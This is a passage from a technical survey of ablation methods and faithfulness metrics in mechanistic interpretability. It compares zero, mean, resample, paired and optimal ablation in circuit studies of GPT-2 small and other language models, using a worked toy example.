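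Later studies use the same formula with other replacement values. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) sets excluded features to zero. Its circuits in Gemma-2-2B have faithfulness scores of 0.07 and 0.23 for two kinds of temporarily ambiguous sentence. The paper describes 0.20 as comparable to the values that Marks and colleagues report, but the baselines in the two studies are different artificial networks. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes the protocol of Marks and colleagues as standard and adds a version that ablates edges.

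### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* uses the formula with values from each prompt's fixed counterfactual partner. Its faithfulness score is therefore a natural direct effect, or a path-specific one for edge circuits, divided by the total effect. Instead of scoring one circuit, it scores a search method by the circuits it finds at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's edges to all of them. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit with a fraction k of the edges, the two metrics are

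CPR = ∫ f(k) dk,

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) rewards circuits that perform the task well, even better than the full network. The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) rewards circuits that match the full network, so 0 is the best score. Since 1 − f is TIE/TE for the excluded part, CMD is the absolute size of that share, averaged over circuit sizes.

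This average gives little weight to small circuits, which are the easiest to interpret. Circuits with less than 10% of the edges make up only a tenth of the range. Under the benchmark's trapezoidal rule and ten circuit sizes, a method that recovers nothing with up to 5% of the edges and everything from 10% upwards gets a CMD of about 0.07, close to the best published values for several tasks. A method that recovers nothing until it includes the whole network gets 0.75, and random circuits score between 0.68 and 0.75.

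The benchmark also reports results when the search and the test use different ablations. These results are for edge attribution patching, a fast linear approximation to each edge's indirect effect. The last column is for a network trained to contain a known circuit. Its score, AUROC, measures how well the method separates that circuit's edges from the rest.

| Values used in the search | GPT-2 small, indirect object (CMD, lower is better) | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice (CMD, lower is better) | Known circuit (AUROC, higher is better) |
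|---|---|---|---|
| Paired | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Mean | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Optimal constant | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.77 |

According to *MIB*, paired values have an advantage because they resemble the test more closely and isolate the difference between the two prompts more precisely. The last column supports the first reason, because paired values lose their advantage when the test is not based on paired patching. The differences in that column are small, though, and come from one network.

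Measuring every edge's indirect effect exactly can still produce a poor circuit. Exact patching had a CMD of 0.02 on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5. *MIB* suggests two reasons: the researchers ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, and the effects of single edges may not predict the effect of ablating many edges together.

Both metrics remain in use, but not always together. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) defines both for a competition based on the benchmark. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives CMD scores for Llama 3.1. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) puts its CMD results in an appendix because it objects to how the metric treats components that oppose the behaviour. A method that correctly gives such a component a large score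 will include it early, which lowers f and raises CMD. This objection holds for small circuits that contain the opposing component without the components it opposes. In larger circuits, leaving out the opposing component can push f above 1, which also raises CMD.

### How far the method moves the score

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies on six choices: the level of detail, whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths, the replacement value, the token positions, the direction of patching, and whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it. No two studies made the same six choices. Miller and colleagues then retested Wang and colleagues' circuit with several combinations of these choices.

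Ablating edges instead of nodes gave much higher scores. The median was well over 100% when the test used edges, mean ablation and the positions named in the hypothesis, although this setting best represents what Wang and colleagues proposed. Edge ablation also cuts any connection between circuit heads that is not part of the proposal. Some of those connections may work against the correct name, which would explain why cutting more of the network can raise the score.

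Resampling from three-name prompts gave lower scores than mean ablation did, though the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. In the running model, resampling gives the higher score, 27% against 17%, because the score curves upwards in M. The score under mean ablation also rose steadily with the number of prompts in the mean, and Wang and colleagues had used only about seven per template. This rise is probably related to the lower scores under resampling, since the mean of a single prompt is just that prompt's value, and mean ablation with very few prompts is therefore close to resampling.

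The order of averaging also matters. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then took the percentage. Taking a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave substantially higher scores. In the running model with paired patching, the two pairs have a faithfulness of 1/9 and 15/35, which average 27%, while the ratio of the averages is 36%. Ratios for single prompts are unstable because the intact score can be close to zero. Miller and colleagues found outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matches the network on average but not on many individual prompts, and scores for even the middle half of the prompts covered a range of up to 50 percentage points. Scores were higher on prompts where the repeated name comes first in the sentence.

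Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, trace such instability to variation in the effects themselves. Exact mediation scores vary widely from input to input, so Méloux et al. describe a component's effect as a random variable rather than a fixed property. Fast approximations add estimation error, and averaging the noisy scores over a data set yields circuits that change greatly when the data or the method's settings change slightly. They recommend routinely reporting a circuit's stability alongside the circuit.

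Even in a Tracr network, which is compiled from a known program, the correct circuit depends on the type of ablation. Miller and colleagues examined a network whose program computes, at each position, the proportion of preceding characters that are "x". One edge carries only information about token positions, which is the same on every input. Resampling preserves that information, so the circuit can leave the edge out, but zero ablation destroys it, so the circuit must include the edge. Conmy and colleagues had taken the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer but searched with resampling, and the search algorithms failed to recover it fully. When Miller and colleagues used the resampling circuit as the answer, all three algorithms recovered it perfectly.

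The correct circuit for a behaviour therefore depends on which ablation the researcher chooses. For indirect objects, Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that decides to output a name, and mean ablation if that decision is taken as given. Using means from general text also broadens what the circuit has to explain. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses means over its networks' pretraining data and argues that mean ablation yields much more complete circuits than patching does. This is plausible, because patching misses components that handle what the two prompts share. The paper also concedes that its circuits are not fully faithful by the standard of causal scrubbing, and that resampling alone was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation in early tests.

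### Fewer components under mean ablation

The size of the circuit shows the same dependence in a study of pruning. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) permanently removed parts of GPT-2 small. Starting at the last layer, they ablated each head in turn and deleted it if the ablation raised the KL divergence from the original network by less than a threshold. In some runs they did the same with MLPs. Deleting a component corresponds to zero ablation, and for mean ablation they replaced the component with a fixed bias vector. They needed no baseline or corrupted prompt because the ablated score is itself what matters in pruning.

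On a task that requires the third letter of an acronym, zero ablation generally kept more components at the same threshold. They could shrink the network by at most 20% before accuracy collapsed. With means, they obtained a network 33% smaller that contained all the MLPs but only two attention heads, and it was right on every validation prompt. A network 66% smaller, with three heads and six MLPs, was right on 83.6%. (These percentages ignore the embedding and unembedding matrices.)

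García-Carrasco and colleagues suggest that a zero is more likely to push later components outside their usual range. Wang and colleagues had similarly suggested that their zero-ablation results were noisy because later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant. A head that supplies only such a constant has to stay in the circuit under zero ablation, but a bias vector can replace it under mean ablation.

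The pruned networks also contained surprisingly few of the heads that earlier studies had found by hand. For indirect objects, a network with all its MLPs and 57% of those heads reached 100% accuracy. Conversely, a circuit can contain most of the manual circuit's nodes and still have low faithfulness, so overlap with a published circuit is a poor substitute for running the ablation. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) took the smallest edge attribution patching circuit that contained at least 90% of the manual circuit's nodes. Its faithfulness was 0% for indirect objects and 51% for Greater-Than.

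### Necessity and the whole-circuit knockouts

Faithfulness tests whether a circuit is sufficient when the rest of the network is ablated. To support a claim that the circuit is *necessary*, a researcher has to ablate the circuit and leave the rest intact, which measures the circuit's TIE if the values are paired. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ran both experiments on the 1,000 indirect-object pairs they had used for single heads, patching at every position:

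| Heads ablated | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 118 heads outside the circuit | 1.44 |
| The 26 heads in the circuit | 4.75 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

On average, ablating every head reduced performance less than ablating the circuit alone, and the same was true on 860 of the 1,000 pairs.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues describe the discrepancy as a cross-interaction between two sets of components. The joint fall is the sum of the two separate falls plus this term:

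3.68 ≈ 4.75 + 1.44 − 2.52.

Ablating the other heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit has already been ablated. If the intact logit difference on these pairs is close to the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured, ablating all heads leaves about −0.1, or almost no preference. Ablating only the circuit leaves about −1.2, which makes the wrong name roughly three times as probable as the correct one. One possible reason the other heads favour the wrong name without the circuit is that some of them still copy names but no longer receive the signal that keeps them from copying the repeated one.

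The 26 heads are still necessary in the ordinary sense, because without them the network no longer prefers the correct name. But the size of the fall doesn't measure their contribution, because about 1.08 of the 4.75 is damage done by the remaining heads. As a share of the fall from ablating all heads, the circuit would account for 129% and the other heads for another 39%. The fall also can't rank sets of heads by necessity. If the task requires the 26 heads, it also requires any larger set that contains them, yet ablating all the heads causes a smaller fall than ablating the 26.

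The circuit's effect also depends on the state of the other heads. It is 4.75 when they are clean, but only 3.68 − 1.44 = 2.24 when they are corrupted. Dividing 2.24 by 3.68 gives a faithfulness score of 61%, well below the 87% of Wang and colleagues. Vaidvanathan and colleagues used paired values instead of means and did not distinguish between token positions, and Miller and colleagues found that each of these changes tends to lower the score. The 1.08 corresponds to an extreme case of the completeness test, where K is the whole circuit.

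Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues found the same pattern when they ablated edges in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024). For both the indirect-object and Greater-Than tasks, knocking out the complete model did less harm than knocking out the published circuit. Knocking out a published circuit was also not always worse than knocking out a random circuit of the same size. This is weaker evidence against necessity than it seems, because knocking out a random set of edges can do a lot of harm if the set includes a few important edges and leaves active the parts that then push towards a wrong answer.

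A small drop is no more conclusive than a large one, since other components can compensate. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because the backup heads took over. That drop understates the role of the name movers, which normally write the answer. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found a milder case of compensation between two early MLPs in the Greater-Than circuit. Mean-ablating MLP1 alone lowered the score by 0.374 and MLP2 alone by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107, so the separate effects add up to about a fifth less than the joint effect.

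## Choosing an ablation and checking the result

Zero, mean, resample and paired ablation measure different effects, so each can be the right choice. Nguyen and colleagues advise researchers to decide first what they want to learn, and then to define the effect as a comparison between two conditions that match that question. Researchers can compute any of these effects in a network, so they can choose based on the question alone.

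### From the question to the runs

| Question | Replacement | Comparison | Running model |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much of the input's effect remains if someone fixes the component? | A constant, on both prompts | Y(x, m) − Y(x', m) | 2 at zero, 4 at the corrupted mean |
| How much of this change of input passes through the component? | The value from the paired prompt | Y(x) − Y(x, M(x')), or Y(x', M(x)) − Y(x') | 14, or 4.5 |
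| How much does performance depend on the component matching its own prompt? | A draw from other clean prompts | Y(x) − Y(x, G(x)) | 2.5 |

For the first question, Nguyen and colleagues describe a city with a programme that prevents childhood injuries, partly by persuading parents to turn down their water heaters. The city then limits water heaters to 120°F by law and sends technicians to every home. The controlled direct effect at 120°F is the effect the programme would still have on injuries. For a network, the corresponding question is whether its answers to two kinds of prompt would still differ after an engineer froze or deleted a head. This scheme needs no matched pairs, but the answer depends on m, the value at which the head is fixed, and there is often no equivalent of the legal limit to determine it.

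Zero is the natural constant if the question is about deleting a component. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) studies attention heads that emerge when post-training turns a model into a reasoning model. It splits a head's output into an average part and a part that varies with the input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the varying part. The study uses zero ablation to measure how turning a group of heads completely off affects benchmark performance, but it does not claim that zero is the only correct choice.

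Mean ablation is better if the component's average output should stay in place. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* lists three objections to mean ablation that date from 2022: it can take the network outside its usual range, it can affect performance unpredictably, and it removes variation that the network may need. The first two also apply to zero ablation. The third applies only if the researcher wanted to keep that variation.

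The second question calls for paired values, the only one of the three schemes that guarantees a score of zero when changing the input doesn't alter the component. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish three cases for choosing the direction of patching. A researcher who assumes a direct effect and asks whether there is also a mediated one should report NDE and TIE. A researcher who assumes a mediated effect and asks whether there is also a direct one should report PIE and the total direct effect. A researcher with no preferred question should report both decompositions.

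The first of these rules is risky in a network with backup components. A component and its backup act like the inputs of an OR gate, so noising only one of them can leave the output unchanged even though both matter. Running both noising and denoising avoids this mistake.

Paired values also require prompts whose tokens line up. Li and Janson give the example of "Paris is a city in the country of" and "Paris is not a city in the country of". The extra word shifts every later token by one position, so patching puts the activations for "a" where those for "city" belong. Matching spans instead of positions, as Haklay and colleagues do, could fix this case. It would help less with another of Li and Janson's examples, in which two sentences of walking directions swap places, because word order is the feature under study.

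Resample ablation can be used to answer the third question on any collection of prompts, and it only inserts values that the component really produces. Clean donors are preferable because corrupted donors add an interventional indirect effect to the drop. Donors should also have the same sentence structure as the prompts. Li and Janson found that resampling causes relatively little loss on the Greater-Than task, which has a single template, and much more on the indirect-object task, where a donor from another template can differ at nearly every position. Part of the larger loss probably comes from the mismatch in sentence structure.

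### When the four direct effects agree

In the running model, the direct effect of the input is 2, 4, 6 or 8, depending on how the researcher fixes the head. All four are averages of the same function,

D(m) = Y(x, m) − Y(x', m),

which is 1 + m² for the first pair and 3(1 + m²) for the second.

| Head's value in both runs | D in pair 1 | D in pair 2 | Average | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 3 | 2 | CDE(0) |
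| Corrupted mean (1) | 2 | 6 | 4 | CDE(1) |
| Random corrupted draw (0 or 2) | 3 | 9 | 6 | NDE^R |
| Own corrupted value (0, then 2) | 1 | 15 | 8 | NDE |

Suppose that within each pair D(m) equals the same number d for every m, though d may differ between pairs. Every row of the table then contains the same entries, and all four effects equal the average of d. This includes the natural direct effect, because Y(x') = Y(x', M(x')) and so NDE equals D(M(x')). It also includes the total direct effect, which is D(M(x)). Subtracting d from the total effect gives TIE, PIE and PE(m), so these are equal too.

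The condition means that Y(x, m) = d + Y(x', m), so changing the input from x' to x shifts the score by the same amount d whatever value m the component takes. Vaidvanathan and colleagues call such a score additively separable, and show that the interaction is then zero even if the score is not smooth. Networks compiled with Tracr often meet the condition because each program variable has its own subspace of the residual stream. In those networks, an interaction requires an operation that reads both the patched variable and something else that the corruption changes, for example to compare two counts.

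The ablation drops can differ even when the direct effects are equal. With the score B + M², all four direct effects are 2, but the clean drop is 6.5 for zero ablation, 5.5 for the corrupted mean, and 4.5 for both resampling and pairing.

Mean and resample ablation give the same average score if the score on every prompt is affine in m, so that Y(x, m) = a + b·m, where a and b may vary between prompts. Averaging the score over random draws G gives a + b·E[G], which is the score at the mean of the draws. The mean must come from the same prompts as the draws.

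This condition applies to whatever number the researcher reports. A logit difference may be affine in m while its squared error is not. Suppose b is the same on all prompts and the donors come from the same data set as the prompts. Mean ablation then gives an expected squared error of b² times the variance of M. Resampling gives twice as much, because its error depends on the difference between two independent values of M. Resampling can therefore look more harmful than mean ablation even in a linear network.

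Resample and paired ablation agree if the covariances in Yu and colleagues' formula sum to zero. They do whenever the component has the same value on every corrupted prompt, or changing the component from one value to another changes the score by the same amount on every clean prompt. The second condition holds for B + M², so the two ablations agree there, even though the score is curved and mean ablation gives a different drop. But a score can be affine on every prompt and still have a nonzero covariance, if prompts with larger values of the component have steeper slopes.

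### The constant that preserves performance best

Li and Janson make the most direct comparison of the schemes and argue for their own measure, which is based on the best performance a network could have achieved on a task without a given component. They measure performance with a loss, the average KL divergence between the predictions of the intact and ablated networks.

In their terms, zero, mean and resample ablation are total, because the replacement is statistically independent of the prompt, and paired ablation is partial.

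An ablation can harm performance in two ways. Deletion removes information about the input that later layers would have used. "Spoofing" inserts false information, which either makes the network treat the input as a different one or contradicts the information in the remaining components. In an example by Li and Janson, a classifier has two possible inputs with opposite labels and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. Without the component's information, the classifier could do no better than give each label a probability of 50%, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. Replacing the component's value with its value on the other input makes the classifier certain of the wrong label, and the loss is infinite. The inserted value is one the component normally takes, so keeping activations within their natural range doesn't prevent spoofing.

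Optimal ablation replaces the component with the constant that gives the lowest average loss. Li and Janson find this constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean. They prove that no total ablation, meaning one that picks its replacement A independently of the prompt, has a lower expected loss. If g(a) is the average loss over prompts with the component fixed at a, then a total ablation's expected loss is the average of g(A) over the draws of A. That average cannot be lower than the minimum of g, which the optimal constant attains.

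We can illustrate the proof with the running model, using the squared error on the two clean prompts as the loss. Fixing the head at 2 gives a loss of 200 and fixing it at 3 gives 50, so resampling from clean prompts gives the average, 125. Fixing the head at the clean mean, 2.5, gives 70.6. The optimal constant is √8, about 2.83, with a loss of 40.

Li and Janson conclude that any loss above the minimum is due to spoofing, because the optimal constant also removes all information about the prompt. The minimum itself may still include some spoofing, if every possible value tells the later layers something false. They compared the methods on the 144 heads and 12 MLPs of GPT-2 small, using the indirect-object task:

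| Ablation | Rank correlation with paired ablation | Mean loss | Optimal loss as a share of this loss (median component) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 0.0584 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 0.0405 | 33.0% |
| Resample | 0.828 | 0.0559 | 17.7% |
| Mean of counterfactual prompts | 0.833 | 0.0412 | 31.7% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 0.0035 | 100% |
| Paired | 1 | 0.0296 | 88.9% |

Mean and resample ablation rank the components about equally well by this standard, so using real activations brought almost no benefit. Zero ablation does much worse. In the last row, the median loss is nearly as high under optimal ablation as under paired ablation, but the mean loss is about eight times lower under optimal ablation. A few components must therefore account for most of the loss under paired ablation. They may be heads that carry names, since a paired value would insert the wrong name.

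The standard is slightly unclear. Li and Janson describe the names in the paired prompts as random and distinct, but their example changes Alice and Bob to Charlie and David and still repeats the first name. A head that only detects repetition would show little effect with that pairing but could show a large one with three unrelated names.

The best 1,000-edge circuit they found for indirect objects had a loss 32% lower under optimal ablation than under paired ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling. The circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand also came closer to the best circuits under optimal ablation. The best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower than the manual circuit's for indirect objects and 42% lower for Greater-Than. With the other methods, even smaller circuits had losses 84% to 85% lower than the manual circuit's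 for indirect objects and 70% to 84% lower for Greater-Than.

Li and Janson take this as evidence that the other methods penalize good circuits for spoofing. That is plausible if the manual circuits are nearly right. But the constants are fitted to each circuit, so they might also compensate for something the circuit lacks. Li and Janson concede that optimal ablation may bring out mechanisms the network did not previously use for the task, though they think a network is unlikely to have many such dormant mechanisms for a complex task.

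Their results on factual recall are harder to explain by fitting. In causal tracing on GPT-2 XL, they replaced the subject's embeddings with a learned constant instead of adding noise, and tested it on held-out prompts. Restoring a window of five late attention layers at the last token then recovered up to 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with at most 20.2% with noise. They trained the constant to make recovery as complete as possible, which could explain the higher peak, but not why windows centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered less than with noise (1.7% instead of 7.0%). The new method seems to separate important layers from unimportant ones more sharply. Both versions measure PIE, but they use different corrupted runs as the baseline.

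### A canonical measure or a choice of estimand

Li and Janson call optimal ablation canonical "in a certain sense" because it gives the unique answer to their question about the best performance a model can achieve without a component. The proof supports this, but it does not show that every study of component importance should ask that question. They also acknowledge that there may be no rigorous way to show that one way of combining causal effects is the correct one.

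Optimal ablation removes the differences among clean prompts but keeps most of what distinguishes them from corrupted ones. The earlier head that outputs 3 on every clean prompt and 0 on every corrupted one may transmit the entire effect of the input. Yet if the task data contain only clean prompts, its optimal constant is 3, so ablating it changes nothing and its measured importance is zero. The problem is milder in the running model, where holding the head at its optimal constant of 2.83 leaves a controlled direct effect of 18 out of 22, although the head's total indirect effect is 14.

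The view of Nguyen and colleagues is therefore the better general rule, and optimal ablation works well for one of the questions it allows. That is the third question in the table above, how much the network needs a component's information about each individual prompt, when the aim is to exclude damage from false information. Optimal ablation also suits pruning that replaces deleted components with fixed bias vectors, as García-Carrasco and colleagues did, because the engineer wants the best possible vector. An engineer who can't add a bias should look at zero ablation, even though its loss is higher.

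The mean is a reasonable substitute in some cases. Li and Janson show that it is the optimal constant if the loss is squared error and the output is linear in the component, with coefficients that don't depend on the component's value. They consider most components far from linear.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Miller and colleagues showed how much faithfulness scores depend on the choice of ablation. Several later studies repeat their own main experiment with a second ablation method, and the outcome depends on what each study measures.

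*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examines how a language model learns from examples in the prompt to add one to the result of every sum. Ablating the heads responsible for the extra one reduced the accuracy of the off-by-one answers to 0% and raised that of the ordinary sums to 100%, whether the replacement was zeros, means over 100 ordinary additions, or values specific to each prompt. This agreement is good evidence that the finding doesn't depend on the replacement. However, accuracy cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so the three methods could have very different effects on the logits and still produce these figures.

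*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), on adapting models to languages with little training data, replaced mean ablation with zero ablation as a check. One test kept only a selected set of heads, and another removed only that set. Scores on the first test varied more under zero ablation. In Llama-3B, keeping only a comparison set labelled "Near-zero" preserved more accuracy on several languages than keeping only the proposed circuit, but removing the comparison set did much less harm than removing the circuit. The paper suggests that other heads were redundant or were interfering with the task. Using the first test alone with zero ablation would have favoured a set of heads that can be removed from the intact model with little effect.

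*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) compares ways to find the backup heads in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit. The choice of which heads to ablate together mattered more than the replacement value. Rankings were scored by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing scores 0.5. Ablating one head at a time gave 0.603 with zeros, 0.691 with resampling, 0.699 with random values of matching mean and spread, and 0.753 with means. Whatever the replacement value, this method can't reveal a backup head that is inactive while the main heads work. A conditional ranking, which scores heads when others are ablated too, gave between 0.941 and 0.974 with the same four replacements.

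### Checks on a reported effect

Four checks show which interpretation of a score is safe. They need two intact runs for each prompt pair and seven ablated runs for each pair and component. With 1,000 pairs and the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, that is about a million ablated runs. In a larger network, a researcher can restrict the checks to the components named in the conclusion.

The first check is to ablate the component on both the clean and corrupted inputs. In the running model, zeroing the head lowers the clean score by 22 and the corrupted score by 2, so the portion eliminated is 20. If the two drops are similar, the component matters about equally with and without the feature, and the clean drop is little evidence about the feature. Testing prompts from unrelated tasks can also show whether the damage is specific to one task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits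 made of whole components passed tests of necessity, but ablating them damaged other tasks as much as their own. Ablating circuits made of neurons damaged their own task far more than others, although few of the neurons recurred across that task's examples.

The next step is to repeat both runs with a second constant. Only a change in the controlled direct effect, such as the rise from 2 to 4 here, shows an interaction with the input, and any share of the total effect then holds only for one particular m. If the controlled direct effect stays the same, the constants tested show no interaction on average. Two constants may still be a poor sample, since the dose of each can differ greatly between pairs. Testing values in between helps to locate a problem. Vaidvanathan and colleagues gradually moved the patched output of six heads from its clean to its corrupted value, and the interaction grew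 roughly in proportion to the distance. A sudden jump would be a reason to look for a threshold or a hidden pathway.

The third check is to patch in both directions and compare the effects. The running model fails this check because its TIE is 14 and its PIE is 4.5, so neither number alone measures the head's contribution. A larger TIE suggests that the head works in combination with other parts, and a larger PIE suggests redundancy, which the researcher can test by ablating several components together. The comparison should also include the average absolute gap per pair, because gaps of opposite sign can cancel in a plain average.

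The final check compares paired donors with shuffled ones. Shuffling the corrupted values among the pairs raises the drop from 14 to 16. If the gap is larger than the sampling noise, the value a prompt would naturally receive is related to how the network uses it, so the resample drop is a poor estimate of mediation. In the extreme case, the paired drop is zero and the shuffled drop is large. The component then carries information that the network needs and that both prompts in a pair share, but it transmits none of the change between them. Nguyen and colleagues recommend stating the approximation explicitly when using an interventional effect in place of a natural one.

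The audit in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* similarly tests fixed sets of heads under removal and both directions of patching, instead of assuming that one circuit will hold under every method. When components were selected for their high scores, the paper also repeats the whole selection procedure with the labels swapped at random within pairs, and checks whether the observed effect is unusual compared with the effects from these repeats. Passing that test doesn't show that the set is the smallest or the only one.

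The report of a result should state the prompts, the replacement, the score and the estimand, in enough detail for a reader to list the runs. For the running model, it could read:

> On two prompt pairs, replacing the head's output in the clean run with its output on the paired corrupted prompt lowered the mean score from 25 to 11. This total indirect effect of 14 is 64% of the total effect of 22, calculated as a ratio of means. The reverse patch, which puts the head's clean output into the corrupted run, gave a pure indirect effect of 4.5, or 20% of the total effect.

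A study of a real network would also report the token positions, a confidence interval and the spread across prompt pairs. If the question was about holding the head fixed, the sentence would instead be: "Holding the head at zero on both prompts reduced the mean effect of the input from 22 to 2, and holding it at its corrupted mean reduced the effect to 4."
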